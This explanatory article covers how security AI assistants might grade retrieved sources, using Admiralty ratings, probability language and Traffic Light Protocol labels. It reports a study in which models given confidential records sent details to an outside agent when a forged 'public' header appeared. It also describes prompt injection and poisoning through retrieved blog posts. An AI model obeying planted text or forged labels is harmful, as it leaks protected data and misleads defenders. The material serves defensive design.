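# Grading the sources of security AI: Admiralty ratings, confidence language and corroboration

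## Why would a security assistant need to grade its sources?

Source grading means rating a piece of information before anyone acts on it, both for how far to trust whoever supplied it and for how likely it is to be true. Intelligence services have long graded informants' reports this way. Computer security teams have a similar problem, since much of what they know about attackers comes from people they have never met. They now pass some of the reading to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a model may receive a government warning and an anonymous blog post in the same batch of text. Whether grading each one would improve the model's answer depends partly on how security teams work and partly on how documents reach the model.

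### Alerts and threat intelligence

A security operations centre watches the computers and networks of a company or public body for attacks and responds to the ones it finds. Detection software raises an alert when something looks unusual, and analysts decide which alerts deserve attention. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, describe analysts who spend much of their time confirming false alarms and may overlook a real attack among them. The volume of alerts makes this worse. Fuchs (2026) writes that an enterprise receives more than 3,000 a day and that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated.

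Analysts judge an alert by comparing it with threat intelligence, meaning reports and data about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. The technical traces are called indicators and can include internet addresses, domain names and file hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents).

*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) follows one attack to show where indicators come from. An employee opens a PDF attachment, and a script inside it downloads malware. The malware contacts a server the attackers control, scans the internal network, breaks into a database through a known flaw and sends out gigabytes of data. Afterwards the victim's analysts can collect the server's address, remove anything that identifies their employer and share the rest. Another organisation then searches its own records for the same address. Sharing helps because attackers reuse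 their tools on many targets, while each target sees only one instance.

The recipient of a shared threat indicator did not observe the attack. Someone in another organisation extracted the indicator, and Vasan and colleagues point out that a mistake at that stage causes false alarms for everyone who uses it. Indicators also go out of date, because attackers give up rented servers and the next tenant may be legitimate.

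Threat intelligence comes from several kinds of sources. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists structured databases, advisories from software vendors, social media and dark-web forums. The *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (Brown and Sfakianakis, 2025), a survey of threat-intelligence staff, found that 90% collect external data and 64% use internal sources.

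### How documents reach the model

A security assistant is a language-model system that helps defenders sort alerts, investigate incidents or answer questions about threats. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports that 78% of 536 security and IT professionals use AI as part of their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. In the same survey, 56% use generative AI to analyse logs, and incident investigation is the most common use of AI overall, at 47%. Every respondent's organisation was already using AI or planning to, so the 78% probably overstates use across the profession.

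Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 people in security operations for *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* and found almost the same figure, 79%, though that includes older machine-learning tools. Only 36% had made AI part of a defined workflow. In the rest of that 79%, analysts use it on their own, often with no agreed way of checking its output. Only three of the 18 threat intelligence writers whom Vasan and colleagues surveyed used language models.

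A language model learns from a fixed body of text, and an address that attackers began renting last week is nowhere in it. The usual remedy is retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in full, in which software fetches relevant documents and places them in the model's input. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, write the whole process as

y = LLM(q ⊕ C)

where q is the analyst's question, C is the retrieved text, y is the answer, and ⊕ means that the software joins the question and the text end to end. To choose C, the software typically converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers that stand for their meaning, measures how close each passage lies to the question, and keeps the k closest. More elaborate assistants, which engineers call agents, repeat the cycle, and what they find in one round shapes what they look for in the next.

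This procedure selects documents that resemble the question, regardless of who wrote them, so anyone who can guess the question can write a document that it may select.

A language model processes all text in the same way, whatever its source. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, explains why by comparing models with databases. A well-built database keeps a user's input separate from the commands it executes, but a language model has no such partition. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it, whether that text is the developer's instructions, the analyst's question or a stranger's web page. The model processes a heading that reads "official advisory" as more tokens, and anyone can type that heading.

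### One alert, four sources

Suppose a workstation at a company has contacted an internet address that nobody there recognises. An analyst asks the assistant whether to worry, and the assistant retrieves the following.

1. An advisory in which a national response team, the government body that coordinates a country's handling of cyber attacks, identifies the address as attacker infrastructure.
2. A post on an unknown blog, whose author describes the address as a harmless update service.
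3. An entry in a community feed, a shared list to which members contribute indicators, with its text copied from the blog.
4. The company's own connection logs, with the times at which the workstation contacted the address.

A simple count of opinions gives two for "harmless" and one for "attacker". That count is misleading because the feed entry only repeats the blog post. The logs are probably the most trustworthy of the four sources, but they show only that the contact took place, not who runs the server. The advisory deserves the most weight on that question, though the response team could still be wrong or out of date.

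Either error can do harm. If the assistant accepts the blog's version, an intruder may stay in the network. If it accepts a mistaken advisory, the company may cut off a service that it needs. One manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues worried that a model could cause this kind of disruption by wrongly blocking a legitimate partner's domain or isolating a critical server.

An experienced analyst would sort most of this out in a minute or two, largely from knowing who the publishers are. The assistant has only the four texts and whatever else its designers give it. Sources also often disagree in this work, and models handle that badly. Meng and colleagues studied how general-purpose and security-specific models fail on threat-intelligence tasks. They attributed a large group of the failures to contradictory knowledge, which they found in about 36% of cases for the general models and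 26% for security agents. In one case, an agent combining several feeds on a single incident blamed two different attacker groups at once. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but better reasoning cannot supply facts about a publisher that are missing from the input.

### False facts and planted instructions

The blogger might simply be mistaken, but the attackers could also have written the blog post themselves. Planting false content where a model will retrieve it is called poisoning, and threat intelligence is vulnerable to it because so much of the material is open. Jia and colleagues list falsified threat reports, altered indicators, misleading data on software flaws and bad advice on fixing them as examples. They add that attackers have the best opportunity when a threat is new, because few genuine documents compete with the false ones for a place among the k closest.

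An attacker can put an instruction in that blog post, such as a sentence telling any AI system that reads the page to close the alert. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. An attacker can also plant a false fact, such as "This address belongs to the update service of an office printer." That sentence contains no instruction, but an assistant that believes it will close the alert, because closing it would be reasonable if the claim were true.

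Most defensive work has targeted injected instructions. Developers train models to give the developers' own instructions priority, mark outside text as data, or run detectors over it. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) presents a specialised local detector for instructions that arrive through retrieval, and its review of earlier research treats poisoning as a separate topic. Filters struggle to catch even injected instructions because, as David C notes, an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways.

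But even a perfect filter for instructions would let the printer sentence through, because it contains no instruction. Marking the page as data does not help much either, because the assistant ought to get its facts from data.

A filter cannot tell from wording alone whether a claim is false, because the same printer sentence would be true of some other address. A checker needs something outside the sentence to compare it with, and for a new threat there may be nothing yet. Jia and colleagues make this argument against defences that examine only content, and add that attackers can copy the format, vocabulary and style of genuine reports. They cite an evaluation in which people, whatever their background, could not tell machine-written threat intelligence from the genuine kind. They propose also looking at where a claim originates and how it spreads. In *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), AI security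 agents consistently adopted some kinds of planted claim.

### What practitioners fear

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, including analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers (who attack their own side to find its weaknesses). Each participant rated five risks of language models: invented answers, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of sensitive data, and over-reliance. Over-reliance scored highest in almost every interview. Participants feared that a model would dismiss a real attack and a tired analyst would not recheck it. One security chief said of the change, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Crowley reaches a similar view from the survey data, and says the biggest AI risk is "an analyst who trusts one" of these tools.

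The interviewers deliberately left poisoning and prompt injection off their list of risks, but participants kept bringing them up. The participants were volunteers, mostly in Western Europe, and all had some experience with language models. So their views show what informed practitioners worry about, but are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

Almost all the interviews also touched on retrieval, and participants expected that a model with real documents in front of it would invent less. Only one reported using it in practice, and the retrieval system that one security chief described trains new staff. Some of the others may use it unknowingly inside a vendor's product. The interviews hardly mention the risk that someone could plant false documents in any collection of outside documents. Many participants wanted the model to show its sources so that they could check its reasoning.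 One analyst warned that such citations are not always reliable, and even an accurate citation only shows where a claim came from, so someone still has to judge how reliable that source is.

Bad guidance is already common. In Bromiley's survey, about two-thirds of respondents said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past 12 months, and 9% said more than 20 times. The question did not separate causes, so these figures include both answers that a model made up and answers that accurately repeated a bad document. Only 30% had confidence in an AI system to confirm a real threat without human review, which is roughly the job in the workstation case.

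### Four questions behind one label

A grade is a label attached to information. People in this field can use labels to answer four separate questions, and confusing those questions causes a lot of trouble.

A source reliability rating reflects the record and access of the person or organization behind a claim. The national response team would score well, and the unknown blogger would have no record to score. Rating the community feed would be a mistake, because the feed only carried the blogger's claim.

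To judge how plausible a claim is, the rater sets the source aside and compares the claim with everything else known about the matter, because a good source can pass on an error and an anonymous blogger can be right. The Admiralty scale, which intelligence services use for such ratings, grades the source and the claim separately, with a letter for the source and a number for the claim.

The question *How sure is the analyst?* concerns a conclusion drawn from the evidence. An analyst might read all four items and judge that the workstation is probably infected, but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on a single advisory. "Probably" describes how likely the infection is, while "low confidence" describes how well the evidence supports the judgement.

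*Who may see it?* The response team might restrict its advisory to the organisations that received it, and mark it accordingly. The marking is a handling rule. The team could apply the same restriction to a well-tested finding or to an early guess that it does not want made public, so an assistant would have no grounds for treating the marking as a sign of quality.

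## What do Admiralty grades and statements of confidence mean?

The Admiralty scale is named after the department that once ran Britain's Royal Navy. It grades sources from A to F and claims from 1 to 6, and the combined grade, such as B2, stays with the report.

Accounts of the Admiralty system's origin differ. Murstad and O'Connor, in *Enhance Your Cyber Threat Intelligence with the Admiralty System*, date it to the early twentieth century. The newsletter pangearesearch, in *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, dates it to 1939, when the Director of Naval Intelligence needed a quick way to evaluate the many reports from ships, agents and allied services. The later date has better support. It rests on a 1968 history by Donald McLachlan, who served in naval intelligence during the war. Ewen Montagu, another wartime member of the division, also credited the system to John Godfrey, the director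 at the time. Both men knew the division under Godfrey, though, so they may have credited him with a practice he only refined. NATO later adopted the scale, which now appears in its intelligence doctrine.

### The letters and the numbers

The definitions below follow *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) and include the tests of logical soundness that pangearesearch takes from NATO doctrine.

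| Letter | Label | Criteria for the source |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competency; a history of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt on these points; valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Doubt on these points; some valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt on these points; some valid information in the past |
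| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competency; a history of invalid information |
| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the source |

| Number | Label | Criteria for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Other independent sources confirm it; logical in itself; consistent with other information on the subject |
| 2 | Probably true | No confirmation; logical in itself; consistent with other information |
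| 3 | Possibly true | No confirmation; reasonably logical; agrees with some other information |
| 4 | Doubtful | No confirmation; possible but not logical; no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | No confirmation; not logical; other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for evaluating the claim |

A letter covers competence as well as honesty, so a sincere source who misunderstands the subject should get a low grade. The letter also applies to one subject at a time, and Murstad and O'Connor warn that a source with an A on one topic does not automatically deserve an A on another.

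Only the number 1 requires confirmation, and the confirmation must be independent, which is harder to check than it sounds. A single uncorroborated report can therefore be graded no higher than A2, however good its source and however sensible its content.

The boundary between 4 and 6 is less clear. The first report of a new attack method may be sensible even though nobody has any other information on the subject. Under the NATO wording, such a report fits neither grade well, because a 4 is supposed to be illogical. Icard's version of the criteria leaves out the words "not logical", which makes the report a 4. Murstad and O'Connor also give a 4 to a newly reported, unconfirmed software flaw. A grade of 4, "doubtful", may therefore mean that a claim looks wrong, or only that it is new.

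### What F and 6 leave open

The worst letter is E and the worst number is 5. F and 6 mean that the rater has no basis for a judgement, which pangearesearch describes as a gap in the analyst's knowledge. Every new source starts at F. F6 is the most common grade in work with openly available sources, where much of the material comes from strangers and nobody can check it quickly. Rejecting everything graded F6 would treat a lack of evidence about a claim as evidence against it.

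People who know the scale seem to understand this. In experiments Icard describes, participants attached probabilities to the labels, and the averages for F and 6 fell between those for the favourable labels (A to C, 1 to 3) and the unfavourable ones (D and E, 4 and 5).

Because F is the last letter on the scale, it can be mistaken for the worst grade, and some published guides make this mistake. *Source Reliability*, an online guide for threat-intelligence analysts, gives F its standard meaning, that the source's reliability cannot be judged. *Source Rating*, on the same website, defines F as "unreliable or deceptive", tells analysts to exclude such sources from decisions entirely, and grades sources of unknown reliability D. If an analyst graded the unknown blogger F under the standard definitions, a colleague using *Source Rating* could therefore discard the post as unreliable or deceptive.

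Even when everyone reads it correctly, an F grade can cover very different sources. pangearesearch points out that a long-established account with a verified identity and an anonymous account created that morning can both receive it, though no working analyst would treat them alike. The scale also doesn't record a source's motive or the age of the information, and both matter with internet addresses that change hands.

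### Grading the source and the claim separately

NATO doctrine requires officers to consider a source's reliability (the letter) and a report's credibility (the number) independently. An improbable report from an excellent source can therefore be graded A5, and a known liar's claim can be graded E1 if independent sources have confirmed it. If officers based the number on the letter, a trusted source's mistake would get a grade that implied it had been checked.

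In the workstation case from the previous section, the analyst grades each report as it arrives, comparing it with what the company already knew but not yet with the other reports.

The advisory gets B2. The source gets a B because government advisories typically qualify for A or B according to *Source Reliability*, and this response team has made a few mistakes. The claim gets a 2 if the analyst also knows that the attackers have rented servers from the same hosting company before, because it then fits the other information but nobody has confirmed it.

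The blog post gets an F for reliability because its author has no track record. It gets a 3 for credibility because the claim is reasonable, since office computers contact update services all day, but nothing ties this particular address to one.

The feed entry gets C3. The letter is C because the feed's record is mixed, since only some members check what they contribute. The number is 3 because the claim is the same as the blogger's.

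The analyst now compares the three. The advisory contradicts the blog post, so the blogger's claim probably drops to 5. But the blog post also contradicts the advisory, and the definition of 5 does not specify how good the contradicting information has to be. If the analyst applied it mechanically, any anonymous blogger could downgrade a government advisory by disagreeing with it. A sensible analyst gives the blogger's objection little weight because of the F, and leaves the advisory at 2 or lowers it to 3 at most. This is compatible with the rule of separate ratings, at least on its natural reading, under which the analyst may not use the blogger's letter to set the blogger's number but may still consider who is speaking when weighing conflicting claims.

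The comparison does not change the letter grades, because an unresolved disagreement adds nothing to any source's record. If the address later proves harmless, the response team will have one more error on its record, but it should lose its B only for a pattern of errors.

The C on the feed entry rates only the feed, which copied the blog. The entry is therefore a second copy of the F-graded report, so their agreement cannot raise the credibility grade of either to 1.

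### A logic for combining the two ratings

Icard analyzes the scale as a logician and argues that officers cannot fully follow the doctrine with the tools it provides. The doctrine requires them to distinguish facts from interpretations, as well as to give separate ratings. But a grade is itself an interpretation, because it records the officer's judgment of a report. A grade of B2 does not show whether the response team watched malware contact the address or inferred the address's purpose from a pattern.

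The rule of rating reliability and credibility separately is also questionable. The definitions of the reliability letters refer to whether a source's earlier information was valid, so the letter partly summarizes how past claims turned out. It would be odd to ignore that record when judging the next claim, and in practice officers do not. Experiments that Icard reviews found that officers see the two ratings as strongly linked, with credibility counting for about three times as much as reliability.

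The scale also does not rank the combined grades. Murstad and O'Connor suggest that software could automatically escalate anything graded B2 or higher. That includes A1, A2 and B1, but it is unclear whether it includes A3 or C1.

Icard proposes a single credibility scale and adjusts the score for the source's reliability. The logic uses a plausibility model, which ranks the situations that might be true from most to least plausible. Before considering the source, the officer uses this ranking to give the message a degree of credibility from 1 to 6. The source's letter then selects an operation that revises this degree to produce the final score. Logicians call such a system dynamic because its operations change beliefs as information arrives.

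To test the result, Icard groups the letters into three bands (A to C, then F, then D and E) and does the same with the numbers (1 to 3, then 6, then 4 and 5). The nine combinations correspond to nine types of message, sorted by whether the content is true, indeterminate or false and whether the source is honest, imprecise or dishonest. Icard's intuitive ranking puts a true message from an honest source first and a false message from a dishonest source last, and the logic's scores give the same order for all nine. This is a check on the logic's coherence, but it doesn't show whether officers would grade better with it.

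Some of the order is debatable. It ranks an honest source's false report above a dishonest source's true one, because the dishonest source meant to deceive. An officer deciding which sources to keep dealing with might agree, but the true report is plainly more useful to an analyst deciding whether to block an address.

Combining the two ratings into a single score also loses information. An A5 and a D2 could get similar scores, but the A5 is a reason to check whether someone has deceived or taken over a trusted source. That warning may be more useful to a security team than the convenience of one number.

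### Fixing the meaning of probability words

The labels on the credibility scale use "probably" and "possibly" as if everyone understood them alike. Sherman Kent's essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) criticizes this assumption. Kent helped to run the CIA board that produced the US government's formal intelligence estimates, and he learned of the problem from one of those estimates.

In March 1951 the board wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording. Their odds of an attack ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

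Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of five terms. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. "Chances about even" meant 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%. They reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they allowed no adjectives before it. So Kent disliked the Admiralty scale's use of "possibly true", grade 3, as a midpoint between likely and unlikely. By his definition, the phrase belongs closer to grade 6, "truth cannot be judged".

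Some colleagues laughed at the table, and others, whom he called the poets, thought it gave language false precision. He could not answer their argument that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer intends it. He gave up on an official vocabulary and settled for nagging people.

Governments later adopted the kind of scale he had abandoned. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set one out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, which binds the agencies ODNI oversees. The directive has two interchangeable sets of likelihood terms and discourages analysts from mixing them. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick.

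| US range | US terms | UK range (approximate) | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance; remote | above 0 to 5% | remote chance |
| 5–20% | very unlikely; highly improbable | 10–20% | highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | unlikely; improbable | 25–35% | unlikely |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 40% to just under 50% | realistic possibility |
| 55–80% | likely; probable | 55–75% | likely or probable |
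| 80–95% | very likely; highly probable | 80–90% | highly likely |
| 95–99% | almost certain; nearly certain | 95% to just under 100% | almost certain |

The two scales mostly agree, but an event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British ranges have gaps between them, and a probability of exactly 50% falls into one. "Realistic possibility" also breaks Kent's rule against adjectives. The argument about these words continues in the United States too, where an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief proposes new standards in which "possible" means 30% to 50%.

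Security teams use these terms too. The Center for Internet Security's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* explains that the center's threat-intelligence team follows the US directive. A security assistant that retrieves one of the team's reports and a British one may therefore find the same word used for two different probability ranges.

### Confidence in a conclusion

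Agencies usually express analytic confidence, meaning how well founded an estimate is, as high, moderate or low.

The UK government bases the rating on the information and sources behind the assessment, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or fast-changing the subject is. A written statement accompanying the rating explains what remains uncertain. Confidence also indicates how likely a judgement is to change.

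Suppose the analyst estimates the chance that an advisory is right from the same team's track record. One team has been right in 7 cases out of 10, and another in 700 out of 1,000. Both records give 70%, so an advisory from either team is "probably" right. Then each team gets its next three cases wrong. The first team's record falls to 7 out of 13, or 54%, and the US term for its next advisory becomes "roughly even chance". The second team's record is 700 out of 1,003, which still rounds to 70%. Both advisories started with the same likelihood, but the analyst had good reason for low confidence in the first estimate and high confidence in the second.

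An analyst who has only the first team's advisory might write, "The workstation is probably infected, but we have low confidence in that judgement." This is coherent, since "probably" means a chance between 55% and 80%, and "low confidence" means that one more report could change that estimate a lot. But ODNI forbids stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so under US rules the analyst would need two sentences, such as "The workstation is probably infected. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on a single advisory with a short record behind it."

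The ban followed complaints from senior officials that they could not tell which measure was which. A paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government institution that trains intelligence staff, traces the history of the problem. It was completed in 2019 and released in 2024. The 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which proved badly wrong, used confidence levels without defining them. Congress then required agencies to express uncertainty properly, and a directive followed in 2007, but it did not define the levels either. Agencies agreed on the names of three levels but not on the criteria. All of them put most weight on the quality of sources, while some also considered how many assumptions the analysis made or how likely deception was. According to the paper, most products probably defaulted to "moderate". The 2015 text of the directive lists what confidence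 may rest on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but still does not define high, moderate or low.

The same authors argue that likelihood and confidence are distinct but not independent. An analyst can sensibly judge with moderate confidence that one country will "probably" invade another tomorrow. They call it nonsensical to combine "almost certainly" with low confidence, since evidence too weak for confidence is also too weak to justify a 95% likelihood. On the Admiralty scale, by contrast, even A5 and E1 make sense.

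### How readers understand the words

In spring 2011, US officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that estimates ranged from 30% or 40% up to 95%, and that President Obama found the discussion confusing, even misleading. They argue that analysts can always condense such a range into a single, clearer figure.

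With numbers, everyone could at least see that the analysts disagreed. Words can hide disagreement, as they did on Kent's board. Wark surveyed intelligence readers and writers for the CIA in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other terms. Even the agreement about "probable" may have been weak. Icard cites a later study by Johnson in which intelligence officers put "probable" anywhere from 10% to 99%, with an average of 51%. "Possible" ranged from 4% to 80%, and "improbable" from 0% to 70%.

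Those officers had no table to consult, and the official scales are supposed to solve the problem by supplying one. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that official vocabularies vary greatly and that few had been tested. The later British scale does draw on research into how an average reader understands the terms.

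The official tables do not seem to help readers much. Wintle and colleagues tested how well readers' interpretations matched the official ranges, and concluded that intelligence agencies' current methods are poor at getting writers and readers to share a meaning. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought the study's measure of agreement was unfairly harsh, but they reached the same conclusion when they re-analysed the data with a more forgiving one.

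## Does a Traffic Light Protocol colour say anything about reliability?

Many threat reports carry a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) colour, either beside an Admiralty grade or in place of one. Senders use the colour to tell recipients how far they may share the information. By design it has nothing to do with reliability, but a reader who sees a red label at the top of a page may not know that.

The protocol began in the United Kingdom to encourage public bodies and private companies to share more information with each other. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, now maintains it for security teams worldwide and published the current version, 2.0, in August 2022.

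### The labels of version 2.0

The definitions below come from the standard itself, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

| Label | With whom the recipient may share | When a sender may use it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Nobody else; in a meeting, only the people present | Nobody can act on the information effectively without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved |
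| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know | As for AMBER, when the sender wants to keep the information inside that organisation |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know | Acting on the information takes support from others, but sharing it beyond the organisations involved carries those same risks |
| GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through publicly accessible channels | The information would raise awareness in the wider community |
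| CLEAR | Anyone | There is little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

An organisation's clients are those who receive cybersecurity services from it, so a security company is not a client of its customers. If the sender of a GREEN report does not define the community, recipients should assume that it means people who work in cybersecurity.

The sender chooses the colour and may add further restrictions. A recipient who wants to share more widely must get the sender's explicit permission.

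Under the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), anyone who passes an AMBER report to a client must give it the stricter label AMBER+STRICT. Otherwise the client could pass it to its own clients, and they to theirs, until AMBER meant the same as GREEN. CISA also notes that the protocol is not legally binding, so it depends on recipients honouring it.

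### Why a colour is not evidence

A sender chooses a colour by considering who could be harmed if the information spread and who needs it for protection. FIRST defines the colours without reference to accuracy, the source's track record or confirmation, and a sender can apply any of them without having checked anything.

Suppose a member of a bank information-sharing group tells the others on a call that intruders may be inside a named payment company's network. The member heard this from a former employee and has not confirmed it. The member marks it RED partly because the evidence is weak, and the story could badly damage the company if it got out and turned out to be false.

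A national response team might spend several weeks confirming that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a popular product, then publish an advisory marked CLEAR because every owner of the product needs to read it. That advisory might earn an A1 on the Admiralty scale, while a rumour with a stricter colour might earn an F3.

Documents with the same colour can differ just as much. NÚKIB's *The New AI Frontier Models Significantly Enhance the Ability to Autonomously Detect* (2026), a threat analysis by the Czech national cybersecurity agency, is labelled CLEAR. The same label appears on a brief by Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a private company, about a US government order. The brief includes a note that all its technical descriptions come from secondary reporting and need verification. The label doesn't help a reader decide which document to rely on.

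A team with a single reliability record could also use several colours in one week. CIRCL's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2*, a guide from Luxembourg's response centre, gives typical uses: AMBER for sending indicators to one organisation, GREEN for notifying a sector, and CLEAR for a public advisory.

### How readers can get it wrong

The most likely mistake is probably to treat restricted information as well sourced. *The Secrecy Heuristic*, by the psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd, describes experiments on this habit in US foreign policy. In one, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, participants judged documents apparently produced by the State Department and the National Security Council to be of higher quality when the documents were secret.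 The experiments used government secrets rather than threat reports, so the result may not carry over exactly, but readers seem likely to make the same inference from a RED label.

There is some basis for inferring reliability from a restrictive colour. The blog Sources and Methods (2013) notes in its summary of the research that secret information is sometimes better, particularly in strategic contexts. Somebody could argue from this that restricted reports deserve extra weight, since they often come from people who handled an incident themselves.

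Raising a report's score because its colour is strict has two problems. If the sender has good access and a good record, the reliability letter already reflects that, and a bonus for the colour would count it twice. Strict colours are also common in the first hours of an incident, when little is confirmed, whereas there has usually been time to review a public advisory. It is unclear whether the sender's access or the early timing matters more, so a designer would not know whether RED should raise or lower a report's score.

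Designers could build this mistake into a retrieval system. Suppose the system scores passages by their similarity to the question, giving the banks' rumour 0.70 and the public advisory 0.80. If the designers multiply the scores of restricted passages by 1.2 because they think private intelligence is more valuable, the rumour rises to 0.84 and ranks above the advisory. If there were room for only one more passage, the assistant would read the rumour and not the advisory. The designers could do similar damage by lowering the scores of all TLP:CLEAR passages because they assume those are common knowledge.

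The colours also resemble a severity scale. Many security dashboards use red for the most urgent alerts, so a reader may think a RED report describes a dangerous attack, but a sender could also use RED for a minor incident with an embarrassing cause. GREEN may look like permission to proceed. CLEAR, which replaced WHITE in version 2.0, may sound like "all clear". In the workstation case, an assistant that misread CLEAR this way would treat an address as harmless because the warning about it was labelled CLEAR.

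### What the colour should control in an assistant

An assistant should use the colour to decide who sees a passage and where its contents may go. When an analyst asks a question, the software should remove every passage that analyst may not see before it ranks the rest. If it instead picks the five closest passages and then deletes three restricted ones, the answer is based on only two, even if the collection holds plenty of others the analyst could have read. RED material should probably stay out of any shared collection, because the label restricts it to individual recipients and a shared collection serves whoever queries it.

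Filtering sources by their Traffic Light Protocol colour can make an answer worse. In the workstation case, suppose the response team marked its advisory AMBER+STRICT, and an outside client of the company asks the assistant about the same address. The software withholds the advisory, which leaves the blog post and the feed entry that copied it, both of which describe the address as harmless. Telling the client that a restricted report was withheld would correct that impression, but would also reveal that the report exists. It is probably safer to send the question to an employee who is allowed to read everything.

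The same rules apply to the assistant's answers, so an answer that draws on both an AMBER passage and a CLEAR one should carry AMBER, unless the assistant can support it from the CLEAR passage alone. CISA allows recipients of AMBER+STRICT information to use it to protect outside organisations, as long as they do not share the document. A security company could therefore look for a suspicious address in a client's logs without passing on the report that named it.

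An assistant also gives information away when it uses outside tools, such as a search engine or a malware-scanning site. TLP colours do not directly cover this. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, adds a separate marking, the Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP), for what recipients may do with information. At PAP:AMBER they may look up an indicator in a public database, but may not submit it to an online analysis service that could share it. They also may not use it to block traffic, presumably because a blocked connection shows attackers that someone has noticed them. At PAP:RED they may not even look it up in a public database.

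Mahapatra's (2026) *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* suggests that designers should not rely on a model to read a label and behave accordingly. In the experiment, each model read an invented customer record and chose between sending a message to an outside AI agent and stopping. Its instructions forbade it to send confidential, internal or sensitive content without authorisation. Each of the ten records appeared with the header "CONFIDENTIAL - INTERNAL ONLY", with the header "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE" and with no header, and its details were the same in all three versions. Mahapatra ran each version four times on each of four models, 480 trials in all, and counted the messages that contained at least one of six details word for word.

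| Model | Confidential header | No header | Public header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The public header made three of the four models more likely to send details out, and Claude Sonnet 5 much more likely. The models rarely leaked details even without the confidential header, so the trials cannot show whether it protects anything. The public header's effect is worrying because anyone who can edit a document can add one. Software that stores the marking separately and checks it before a message leaves would not depend on how the model reads the page.

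### Does sending text to a model provider count as sharing?

Many assistants run on a model that another company hosts, so they send every passage they retrieve to that company's computers. FIRST has not settled whether this counts as sharing under the protocol. The standard does not mention AI models, and it lets the designers of automated exchanges decide how to use TLP in them, as long as that use complies with the standard. FIRST's working group on the protocol was drafting detailed use cases in 2024.

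On a plain reading of the standard, putting AMBER material into a model run by another organisation counts as sharing it. The UK NCSC's *ChatGPT and large language models*, an early piece of guidance, explains that a model's provider can see the queries. The provider is the company's supplier, not its client, so the permission to share AMBER material with clients does not apply.

Agencies disagree, though, about whether ordinary suppliers may receive AMBER information. CISA forbids recipients to pass it to an outside cybersecurity provider without the sender's permission. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* (2024) likewise rules out giving an AMBER report to the vendor of one of the recipient's security products. ANSSI allows contractors to receive AMBER information if they use it only to protect the recipient's systems, and FS-ISAC, a sharing group for the financial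 sector, allows its members to give it to service providers for a similar purpose. An assistant that holds AMBER reports from CISA and ANSSI may therefore need to check who issued each one before sending it to a hosted model.

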